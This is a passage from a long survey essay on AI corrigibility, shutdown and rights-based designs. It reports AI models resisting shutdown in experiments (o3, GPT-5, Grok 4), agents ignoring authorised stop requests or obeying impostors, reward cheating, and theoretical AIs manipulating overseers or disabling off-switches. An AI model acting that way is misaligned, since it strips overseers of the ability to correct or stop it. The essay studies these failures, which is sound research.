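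Nobody has settled how to build a quantilizer, either. One contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training one an open problem. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* objects that a quantilizer still depends on a utility function, and explores designs without one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation because it makes the agent worse at planning and acting in general, whether or not the particular task is dangerous. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an AI learns to plan.

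### Tests on language-model agents

The agents in the grid worlds and SafeLife were small systems that learned a single game, so their scores are weak evidence about today's agents, which are mostly built on large language models. More recent tests deal mainly with over-optimisation. In work described in DeepMind's report, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents only on outcomes within a short horizon and on whether an overseer approved of each step. The agents avoided multi-step strategies for cheating the reward, including in a programming task where the agent wrote its own tests. An AI trained this way would have less reason to learn a forty-year plan for the town, but it could still lock the track this afternoon.

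*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. Several weaker overseers score each action, and the penalty gets stronger after bad outcomes. This method kept the rate of violations close to a target chosen in advance.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a failure of over-optimisation in a benchmark where agents manage a business for 90 days. The researchers first trained an agent on how many onions to order each morning. Its score on that decision rose reliably, but the value of the business over the 90 days fell. The score rewarded large orders without counting their effects on everything else that shared the same trucks, storage and working capital. In early versions, the storage dock turned away as many as 306 cases in a quarter.

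The onion agent ran into the omitted-variable problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, though it worked in an ordinary business and had no great power. But the business itself bore the losses, and Farquhar and colleagues were testing whether agents would cheat. Neither experiment measured how many options other people had left, so direct evidence about this still comes mostly from small simulated worlds.

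## The case for an AI that accepts correction

The designs so far all depend on the council getting the objective, the list of people's goals or the strength of a penalty right before it turns the AI on. Supporters of corrigibility expect the council to make mistakes, because people often discover what they care about only when they lose it, and nobody can foresee every way a capable AI might run a town. So the residents need somebody who can still change the AI's instructions, or turn it off, after it has stopped the tobacco deliveries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports this view, because a person in the model who keeps updating an incomplete objective can keep gaining from it.

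A maximiser usually scores better if nobody changes its objective, which gives it a reason to resist correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what an AI without this incentive would look like. They define a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. A town AI that would stop whenever a councillor pressed its off button wouldn't qualify if it had manipulated the councillors into never pressing it. A corrigible agent should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and stay correctable even as it builds new agents or rewrites itself.

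Soares and colleagues reject the idea of deducting points from an AI for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because an AI that would gain from misleading its programmers still has a reason to look for tricks that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They think it's a mistake to build an AI that searches for such tricks, even if the search would probably fail.

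### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, in which an AI acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. They wanted an objective that makes the AI shut down after a press but gives it no reason to prevent or cause one. The AI should pursue its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

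The simplest way to try to make an AI accept shutdown is to give it the normal score if it keeps running and a fixed score if it shuts down. Suppose the town's AI has an expected score of 100 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that the council will press its shutdown button. The AI could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either would reduce its expected score to 95 if it kept running.

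| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | **91.5** | 63.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 130 | 115 | 98.5 | **126.5** |

The AI resists being shut down if the reward for shutting down is too low, and tries to get its shutdown button pressed if the reward is too high, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 100 points works here, but it would be too low if the AI found a better treatment and expected 150 points from carrying on.

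Stuart Armstrong's answer to this, utility indifference, adjusts the reward as the AI's expectations change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI's utility after its first action $a$ is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

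where $U_N$ scores the normal goal and $U_S$ rewards shutting down properly. The adjustment $f$ makes the two cases equally good in expectation, so the AI won't give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press. After a press, nothing the AI does can alter $f$, so it gets the most points by shutting down.

The AI has no reason to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that has to write software for heavy machinery. In the following version, which uses invented figures, software that responds to the button takes slightly longer to write.

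| | Machines stop after a press | Machines carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 50 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment $f$ | 49 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The adjustment cancels the penalty of 1,000 points, so the AI skips the extra work and builds machines that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI won't sacrifice any progress on its normal goal, however small, to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

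The AI also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, it expects 10, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. So it builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad news so that people would shut it down.

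Later work fixed some of these problems by adding assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can work if, among other things, people stay vigilant and the AI can still obey a stop order whatever it did earlier. The second assumption requires that any agents the AI has built can be stopped too, which indifference doesn't ensure. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a safety layer, with a proof that covers many "non-hostile" worlds, where nothing is strong enough to break the layer. Cruder versions of indifference can fail sooner. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that if the AI receives only the value it would expect after reaching a place where people can stop it, it may avoid that place.

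Somebody also has to define what counts as shutdown. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger bystanders if it stopped immediately, but making the site safe first could require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

Utility indifference compensates the AI when a human presses the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the press as information about what the human wants. The robot in the paper tries to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what that utility is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the human free to switch it off.

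Suppose the robot believes that an act has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. A well-informed human would allow the act when it was good and stop it when it was bad, so leaving the choice to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot keeps its off-switch because letting the human decide serves the robot's own goal better than either alternative.

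Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by letting a rational human decide whether to switch it off, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its planned action might be either good or bad. The proof assumes that the human's choice depends on how good the action is. If the robot treats a press of the off switch as a random event, it never gains by waiting to see whether one comes. This is also why Heitzig and Potham's robot could have a reason to disable its pause button.

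The benefit of asking disappears once the robot is certain of the act's value. If it knows that the act is worth +10, acting and asking are both worth 10 when the human never errs, and any chance of human error makes asking worse. The next table assumes that the human errs equally often whether the act is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Act at once | A faultless human decides | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
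|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, the robot gives up on the act if the human is too unreliable. In the others, it acts without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they reach a similar conclusion. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for a human who tells the robot what they prefer. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off-switch only if it remains uncertain.

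The town's protection therefore weakens as the AI learns about the residents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli and colleagues that an AI with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by obeying their orders. If the model is accurate, the smoker loses only the freedom to make mistakes, which may still matter to the smoker. But the council needs its off-switch most when the AI is confident and mistaken. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that must maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and is unsure only how to do it. It would listen to people to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfied them more, then resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them.

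*The Veto Variable* notes that an AI might prefer to disable the switch, collect the same information elsewhere and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that the AI might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI with private information will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when it is trying to help a perfectly rational human. Imagine an AI that is deciding whether to give a patient a drug. Only the AI knows whether the patient has a weak heart, and only the patient knows whether the drug has harmed relatives. Each has an independent 50% chance of being true. The drug is worth −30 if both are true and +10 otherwise.

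If the AI always asks, patients with a family history refuse, because the drug is worth −10 to them on average. The others accept, so this policy is worth 5. If the AI asks only patients with weak hearts and gives the drug to everyone else without asking, the policy is worth 7.5. In this case the AI could solve the problem by telling patients their test results. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also found that limited communication can make an AI defer less often.

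### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, an approach that doesn't rely on the AI being unsure of anything. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. One of the usual conditions is that preferences are complete. Thornley drops it because, if an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown.

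Someone with such preferences might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can represent these preferences, because pistachio would have to equal both mints even though one mint ranks above the other. Thornley wants an AI to prefer one trajectory (a possible "life" from start to shutdown) to another only when both have the same length. When the lengths differ, it should choose at random, however much better one trajectory is.

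Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never acts to change when it shuts down if doing so would give it a worse result for some shutdown time and a better result for none. In one scenario from a test that Thornley and others gave to language models, the model has to summarise a legal case and can spend some of its effort on making a later shutdown more likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
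|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend effort on staying on | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser would spend the effort because 5.5 is more than 5.1. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because the effort would make the summary worse whether shutdown came early or late. Since resisting shutdown nearly always uses up time or resources, Thornley concludes that these agents would almost never resist. His argument covers an agent with entirely the wrong goal, such as making paperclips, which the off-switch game does not.

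Thornley discusses several exceptions. The paperclip agent might happen to build its factory on top of the only shutdown button, so designers could provide several buttons. It might build other agents that resist shutdown, although Thornley argues that exact copies would share its neutrality and that other kinds would be harder to make. Or it might see escaping shutdown as a sign of its own power, and so expect a better result if it escapes. Thornley thinks such an agent would use very few resources to resist and would probably fail.

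*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to train this behaviour by giving agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds. In new worlds, agents trained with two versions of the method used their time 11% and 17% better than ordinary agents. The researchers then trained four language models on written choices about shutdown and tested them on problems like the legal summary. They corrected their results in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options had affected the earlier ones.

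| Share of answers that paid to influence shutdown | Ordinary training | New training | Ordinary training, small gain | New training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training had an effect. Two of the models paid less than half the time when the gain was small, which randomness alone would not explain. But a fully neutral model would never have paid, and on the main test these models still paid 66% to 93% of the time. Their choices were also hypothetical, so the results show little about how an agent would behave while doing real work.

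Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects mainly that this neutrality makes agents less useful. A neutral agent that can collect one coin in a short run or a thousand in a long one would still choose between them at random. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax". Thornley replies that neutral agents can still invest for the future. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Thornley's full decision rule adds up the results for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each one is. With equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Investing is sensible if the agent will probably still be running at the next step. But it would also invest if it had a 99% chance of shutting down first, unless its training gave more weight to the shorter run.

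Thorstad also doubts that it's so hard to get a capable AI to stop before it causes a catastrophe. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI could prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it respects people's wishes or because the request is evidence of danger. This is a fair reply to theorems that leave out the request. It is less reassuring for the smoker, because an AI that would never cause a catastrophe could still take away a good deal of the smoker's freedom.

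### Putting correction first

Even a neutral agent may do harm until somebody stops it, and it doesn't have to help anyone notice the harm. Max Harms would therefore make corrigibility, which means keeping its principal able to correct it, the AI's only goal. If the AI also wanted the town to be healthy, it would sometimes have a reason to resist correction. Harms also hopes that an AI with a slightly wrong version of this goal would help its principal find and fix the mistake.

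*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) lists possible ways to train such a model, such as rewarding it on a formal measure of corrigibility as it practises with simulated principals, or having it learn from people's judgements about whether it deferred to them and empowered them. These are plans for experiments, so the idea has no test results comparable to those for neutral agents. The main worry is that people still have to write the measure or make the judgements. An AI that maximised a poor measure of its principal's control could go as badly wrong as one that maximised a poor measure of health.

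*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the ordinary task but ranks it last. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth and having a low impact. Each aim outweighs everything below it. If the score for health has a cap, and even a small failure to defer lowers the total score by more than that cap, the failure can't become worthwhile however capable the AI gets. With the council's deduction of 7.5 years, it could become worthwhile for a more capable AI.

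Nayebi proves that this design is exactly corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game with private information. A further theorem covers agents that create other agents over many steps, where utility indifference failed. If the AI has learned each aim to within a small error and plans almost perfectly, the chance that it violates any of the safety requirements stays below a limit. Teaching the AI to recognise deference, truthfulness and the rest accurately remains an ordinary but difficult problem. Ranking the aims makes some errors more serious, because a tiny, mistaken gain in "deference" would outweigh any loss to the town's health. Soares and colleagues foresaw a similar difficulty: an AI that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might use vast resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

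*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these three approaches in one model. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. The model treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the AI's task.

### Whom correction protects

Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" safety target than human values as a whole. Corrigibility is neutral about what the principal wants, but it doesn't treat the principal and everyone else alike. If the council is the principal and orders the AI to close the mountain track, a perfectly corrigible AI closes it. The AI will reopen the track if the council changes its mind, but the climbers can only petition the council.

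This problem doesn't appear in the off-switch game because the game has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this human could stand for the whole of humanity, but humanity can't control a switch as a single agent. Suppose that closing the track is worth +10 to the council and −20 to the climbers. If the council holds the switch, it lets the AI close the track, and the AI takes this as evidence that closing it was right.

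A corrigible AI could even leave the residents with less room than they had before. A council that wanted to confine the climbers used to need police officers, drivers and clerks, and some of them might have refused. An AI that does all their work and accepts every order removes that obstacle. Giving each resident an off-switch would let any one of them close the clinic for everyone. A majority vote would prevent that, but it wouldn't help a smoker in a town of non-smokers. Who the AI answers to, and whether others can contest that principal's decisions, therefore matter as much as how well the AI obeys.

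One response is to have the AI obey its principal only within limits that protect other people. Anthropic does something like this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may argue with Anthropic and refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage its work, or resist shutdown or retraining to get its way.

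Under the constitution, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude and the people who use those products, and Claude should generally trust them in that order. A business can restrict what Claude does for users, but it can't turn Claude against their basic interests. If someone like the climbers wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should usually lean towards respecting their choice. Claude should also consider the interests of people who aren't its principals. It must never help anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate power, because such seizures have usually needed the cooperation of many people, like the town's police officers and clerks.

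OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. The December 2025 version sets out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. It says a model should not adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. When a model works independently, it should stay within an agreed scope that includes a time limit. Developers and users must also follow some rules that protect other people, including limits on using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

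Both companies therefore want their models to accept correction but not carry out every order. This protects more people than pure corrigibility would, but it relies on the model's judgement about which orders are illegitimate or too harmful, and corrigibility was supposed to reduce that reliance. Anthropic limits the danger of bad judgement by allowing Claude to refuse orders but not to resist correction. If Claude refused to confine the climbers, it would protect them only until someone with control over the model retrained it or the council found a more obedient one.

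### How current models respond

Published rules are useful only if models follow them. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions.

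In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of task and stop request. They inserted stop requests into records of work in progress and collected 63,000 responses from seven models, which could check whether each request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. These may not be their real reasons, but an AI can keep working after being told to stop without having any concern for its own survival.

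When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. The models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 unauthorised requests, while Qwen stopped for none. An AI that anybody can stop gives its principal no more reliable control than one that ignores requests, so an AI that accepts correction has to distinguish authorised corrections from unauthorised ones.

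Low failure rates would mean less if models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. Tests based on real work may help, since outside judges found Biyani and colleagues' developer sessions harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark tasks.

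## The case for rights and boundaries in place of one objective

An AI that accepts correction does not protect the climbers from whoever corrects it. The last of the five views would protect them from both the council and the AI by giving each resident some matters that nobody else may decide. On this view, the council's mistake was to give its AI a ranking of possible states of the whole town, because such a ranking covers everything, including what happens in each resident's kitchen. However good the ranking is, some kitchens will score lower than they could, and the AI will have a reason to improve them.

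### Other people's business

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares two kinds of agent that want paperclips. One is the paperclip maximiser, nicknamed "Clippy". The other is a sect of humans who buy paperclips with their own money and stack the boxes neatly in their backyards and garages. They obey the law and treat their neighbours kindly. Their values are as strange as Clippy's, but by ordinary liberal standards they are no more of a problem than a neighbour who listens to noise music or watches bad television drunk.

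Carlsmith calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what somebody does within a space that is properly theirs. Most theories of what makes a world good imply meddling preferences, because they judge the whole world, including what people do in their own backyards. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, counts an evening of bad television as a loss if Mozart would have given more pleasure. Giving Clippy this nobler goal wouldn't make other agents safe, since a welfare maximiser could also have a reason to replace them. Carlsmith thinks decent people also differ from Clippy in giving some weight to what other agents want simply because those agents want it.

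Carlsmith would still cross a boundary to stop child abuse or genocide, and notes that the usual reason for crossing one is to stop a worse violation inside it. But if someone woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers who felt no pain and not much joy, he thinks that person should mostly leave it alone.

Carlsmith concedes that a ranking could respect boundaries if it ordered worlds solely by how well agents keep to the rules about them, regardless of what agents do within their own boundaries. He says only that people rarely propose such a ranking. His argument therefore counts against the objectives people usually suggest for a powerful AI, but leaves open whether someone could write a better one.

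Carlsmith also admits that boundaries don't guarantee a good future. Suppose the paperclip sect is cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and comes to own most of the universe through fair trades and honest politics. Other people keep secure backyards that are huge by today's standards, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. He would call that a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing the neighbours and taking their land. In an even bleaker version, love, joy and even consciousness disappear without anyone breaking a rule.

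### Constraints and goals

The council could put rights into the AI's instructions as a goal, telling it to minimise violations, or as side constraints, which forbid it to violate a right even to prevent more violations by others. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates it with a killer, W, who is about to murder three people. A can stop W only by killing B, who has threatened nobody. If A's goal is to minimise murders, A should kill B, because one murder is fewer than three. If the right not to be killed is a side constraint, A must leave B alone, and W is to blame for the three deaths.

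Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* lists a similar case about an innocent man and an angry mob. In the town, this could be a mob that will imprison three residents in a cellar unless the AI locks up a man it knows to be innocent. An AI that minimised wrongful imprisonment would lock him up.

Nozick prefers constraints because people lead separate lives. Someone who puts up with a painful operation benefits later, so the pain and the benefit fall within one life. When the AI locks up the innocent man, he is harmed and other people benefit. Nozick thinks talk of an "overall social good" hides this. According to the encyclopedia's entry, his argument has a gap, because a utilitarian can hold that smaller losses are better than larger ones, whoever suffers them, without believing in a social being that enjoys the total.

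Richard Arneson objects in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that rights should count for a lot without showing that nothing can outweigh them. Nozick himself left open whether rights hold in the face of "catastrophic moral horror". But if rights only have a large weight, the council is again weighing the smoker's rights against other benefits, and a capable enough AI may find benefits that outweigh them.

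The smoker's protection also depends on what kind of right it is. In one chapter, Nozick allows people to cross a boundary without consent if they compensate the person in full. This would not protect the smoker, because an AI that takes away the tobacco and adds ten healthy years has, by its own reckoning, more than compensated for the loss. According to the encyclopedia, a ban on sacrificing one person for another does not rule out forcing a benefit on someone. In a later chapter, Nozick treats a right as the right to decide, which no compensation can replace, and only this stronger kind stops the AI from taking the tobacco.

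*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) draws on Immanuel Kant to argue for the stronger kind. A patient may refuse a treatment for fear of the pain, while knowing it would be better to have it. An AI that tries to satisfy the patient's preferences about their life as a whole may conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate them into it. Wright's AI would respect the refusal first and offer help with the fear second. Both AIs might begin by reassuring the patient, but if that failed, only Wright's would have to stop. The rule protects the patient less if the AI is so persuasive that its reassurance always works.

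### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that protected choices can conflict with the apparently harmless rule that society should prefer one option to another if everybody does. His example has two people, a prude and a lewd reader, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude had to.

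| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society lets each person decide whether to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does. The prude would rather not, so "nobody reads" must rank above "the prude reads". The lewd reader would like to, so "the lewd reader reads" must rank above "nobody reads". Finally, both of them prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd reader reads", so society must too. Put together, these give

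$$\text{lewd reads} \succ \text{nobody reads} \succ \text{prude reads} \succ \text{lewd reads}$$

where $\succ$ means "ranks above". Every option loses to another, so there is no best one. A single set of preferences like this is enough to prove Sen's theorem, because the theorem says only that no rule can meet these demands for every set of preferences people might have.

The clash arises even when the two choices have no option in common. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) states the theorem for four separate options. Suppose Ann has the final say between *a* and *b* and ranks *a* higher, while Bob has the final say between *c* and *d* and ranks *c* higher. If both also prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, the ranking runs in a circle from *a* through *b*, *c* and *d* back to *a*.

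So the council can't have an AI that does all three of these things whatever the residents want: rank outcomes by the residents' preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two residents the last word on some private matter. An AI that adds up people's satisfaction doesn't guarantee them the last word on private matters. If it awards two points for a first choice and one for a second, "the prude reads" gets 3 points, "nobody reads" gets 2 and "the lewd reader reads" gets 1, so the AI would make the prude read the book.

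The theorem doesn't show that maximising causes the clash, because a council that voted on everything would face it too, and so would a much less capable AI. The theorem allows objectives that protect private choices, as long as they sometimes go against a unanimous preference. It also doesn't establish how often the clash occurs. If the prude and the lewd reader each cared only about their own reading, there would be no clash.

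The simplest solution is to let each person decide and accept the result. The lewd reader then reads the book, although both would have preferred that the prude read it. Rights settle private matters first, and any ranking covers only what is left. Another solution is to ignore meddling preferences, so that the unanimous preference no longer counts. The lewd reader still reads the book, but somebody has to judge which preferences count as meddling.

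The two could also make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the lewd reader promises not to. Both would be better off, and neither would lose a right, since each would have chosen to waive it. But the prude would be tempted to skip pages and the lewd reader to borrow another copy, so an AI that enforced the deal would have to watch them read. A capable AI could also resolve the conflict by changing what the residents want until they stop caring about each other's reading. That would make the ranking consistent, just as removing the craving solved the smoker's problem.

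Rights like these fit private matters better than shared ones. Individual control may be suitable for smoking at home, but not for the chlorine in a town's water. *Single-crossing dominance* gives the example of state surveillance, where Sen's condition would require at least two individuals to have dictatorial power over some part of it.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. In the example, two people judge three possible statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). The first person ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both people's choices can be respected without the contradiction that Mishra claims. The protected choices put 3 above 1 and 2 above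 3, and the only unanimous preference also puts 3 above 1, so the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies them all. For a contradiction, the second person would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3, like Sen's lewd reader.

The theorem holds despite the faulty example, but it shows only that some sets of preferences cause a clash. It doesn't show, as Mishra infers, that any AI trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. A chatbot can also give different answers to different people, and the clash arises only where everybody has to live with the same result, as they would if one AI ran the town.

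### Boundaries as limits on the flow of information

A list of rights written for humans may not fit other agents, and an AI could misread it. The researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define boundaries without relying on law or morality. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the world into four parts: a living thing's inside, $V$, which he calls the viscera; the active boundary, $A$, through which it acts; the passive boundary, $P$, through which the world affects it; and the environment, $E$, which is everything else. For a person, $V$ would include their thoughts, $A$ their speech and movements, and $P$ what they see and hear.

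If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the inside only through $P$, and the inside affects the environment only through $A$. Critch measures how far the first condition fails, which he calls infiltration, as

$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the results over time, for instance by averaging them. It is the number of bits that the environment reveals about a person's next thoughts and actions to somebody who already knows their present thoughts, actions and perceptions. When it is zero, what the person does next depends only on themselves and on what they perceive. Exfiltration is the reverse, information that leaks out without passing through the person's actions, as it would if the AI could scan the smoker's brain from across the street.

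Suppose the AI puts an implant in the smoker's brain and flips a fair coin each morning to decide whether to switch off the craving. The signal bypasses the smoker's senses, so infiltration is one bit a day. A leaflet causes no infiltration because it reaches the smoker through their eyes.

An agent can cross another's boundary without violating it. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey opens up through its own decision-making process, Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary. Critch suspects that many kinds of living things would arrive at similar norms about boundaries, because outsiders can observe a boundary more easily than a preference. He labels this speculation, though he thinks it may lead to a theorem.

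The measure has two gaps that matter for the town. If the AI sent its signal every morning without fail, it would control the craving completely, yet infiltration would drop to zero because a signal that never varies carries no information. To catch this, the measure would have to account for what would happen if somebody changed the signal. The second gap is harder to close. The remark that makes the smoker stop wanting to smoke enters through their ears, like any other remark, so an AI with a detailed model of the smoker could steer them entirely through $P$ without any infiltration.

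### A minimal standard for safety

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, hopes to use boundaries as a basic safety standard for the first very powerful AIs. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes his 2022 "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which holds that there is a list of features of the future, simple enough for people to understand, that each score zero at best and negative otherwise. According to the hypothesis, humanity will probably survive if every score stays near zero, and keeping them there is feasible. Davidad expects many of the features to be boundary violations. The standard would require more than not killing everyone, but much less than everything people value.

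An AI that only protected people's boundaries would deliberately leave many harms unaddressed. It would act against violence and pandemics, which cross a person's boundary from outside. Cancer grows within the boundary, so the AI would have no mandate to prevent it, even in a smoker.

Davidad has suggested more than one way to use boundaries. In a 2023 version, people keep a superintelligent AI in a box and take from it only plans for limited tasks, after verifying that the plans violate nobody's boundaries. This test is much like a side constraint. In an earlier sketch, an AI acts as a "night watchman" whose score depends on the citizen whose boundaries suffer the worst violation, or who falls furthest short of a basic share of natural resources. Its goal is protection, so it could violate one person's boundary slightly to spare another person something worse. Because its score depends only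 on the worst case, one murder would also count the same as three equally bad ones.

The more recent *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes giving a superintelligent AI the narrower job of keeping peace between countries. If the AI saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion would fail, and if necessary destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would also prevent large-scale bioterrorism, stop or audit the training of rival superintelligences, and block early claims to other parts of the galaxy, but it would leave ordinary crime to national governments. Anyone trying to shut it down or change its aims would have to follow a procedure agreed in advance, and changing its duties should require a consensus of the major powers.

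Such an AI would leave people a lot of room, since it would have no views on health, smoking or mountaineering. But besides preventing invasions, it would also prevent "underhanded" negotiating tactics, such as a threat to publish offensive drawings unless the other side signs a treaty. To do that, it would need to judge which kinds of pressure are fair, and countries disagree about this much more than about invasions. The proposal also allows for the possibility that the founding powers might demand exceptions, perhaps including one for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

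### Where the lines run

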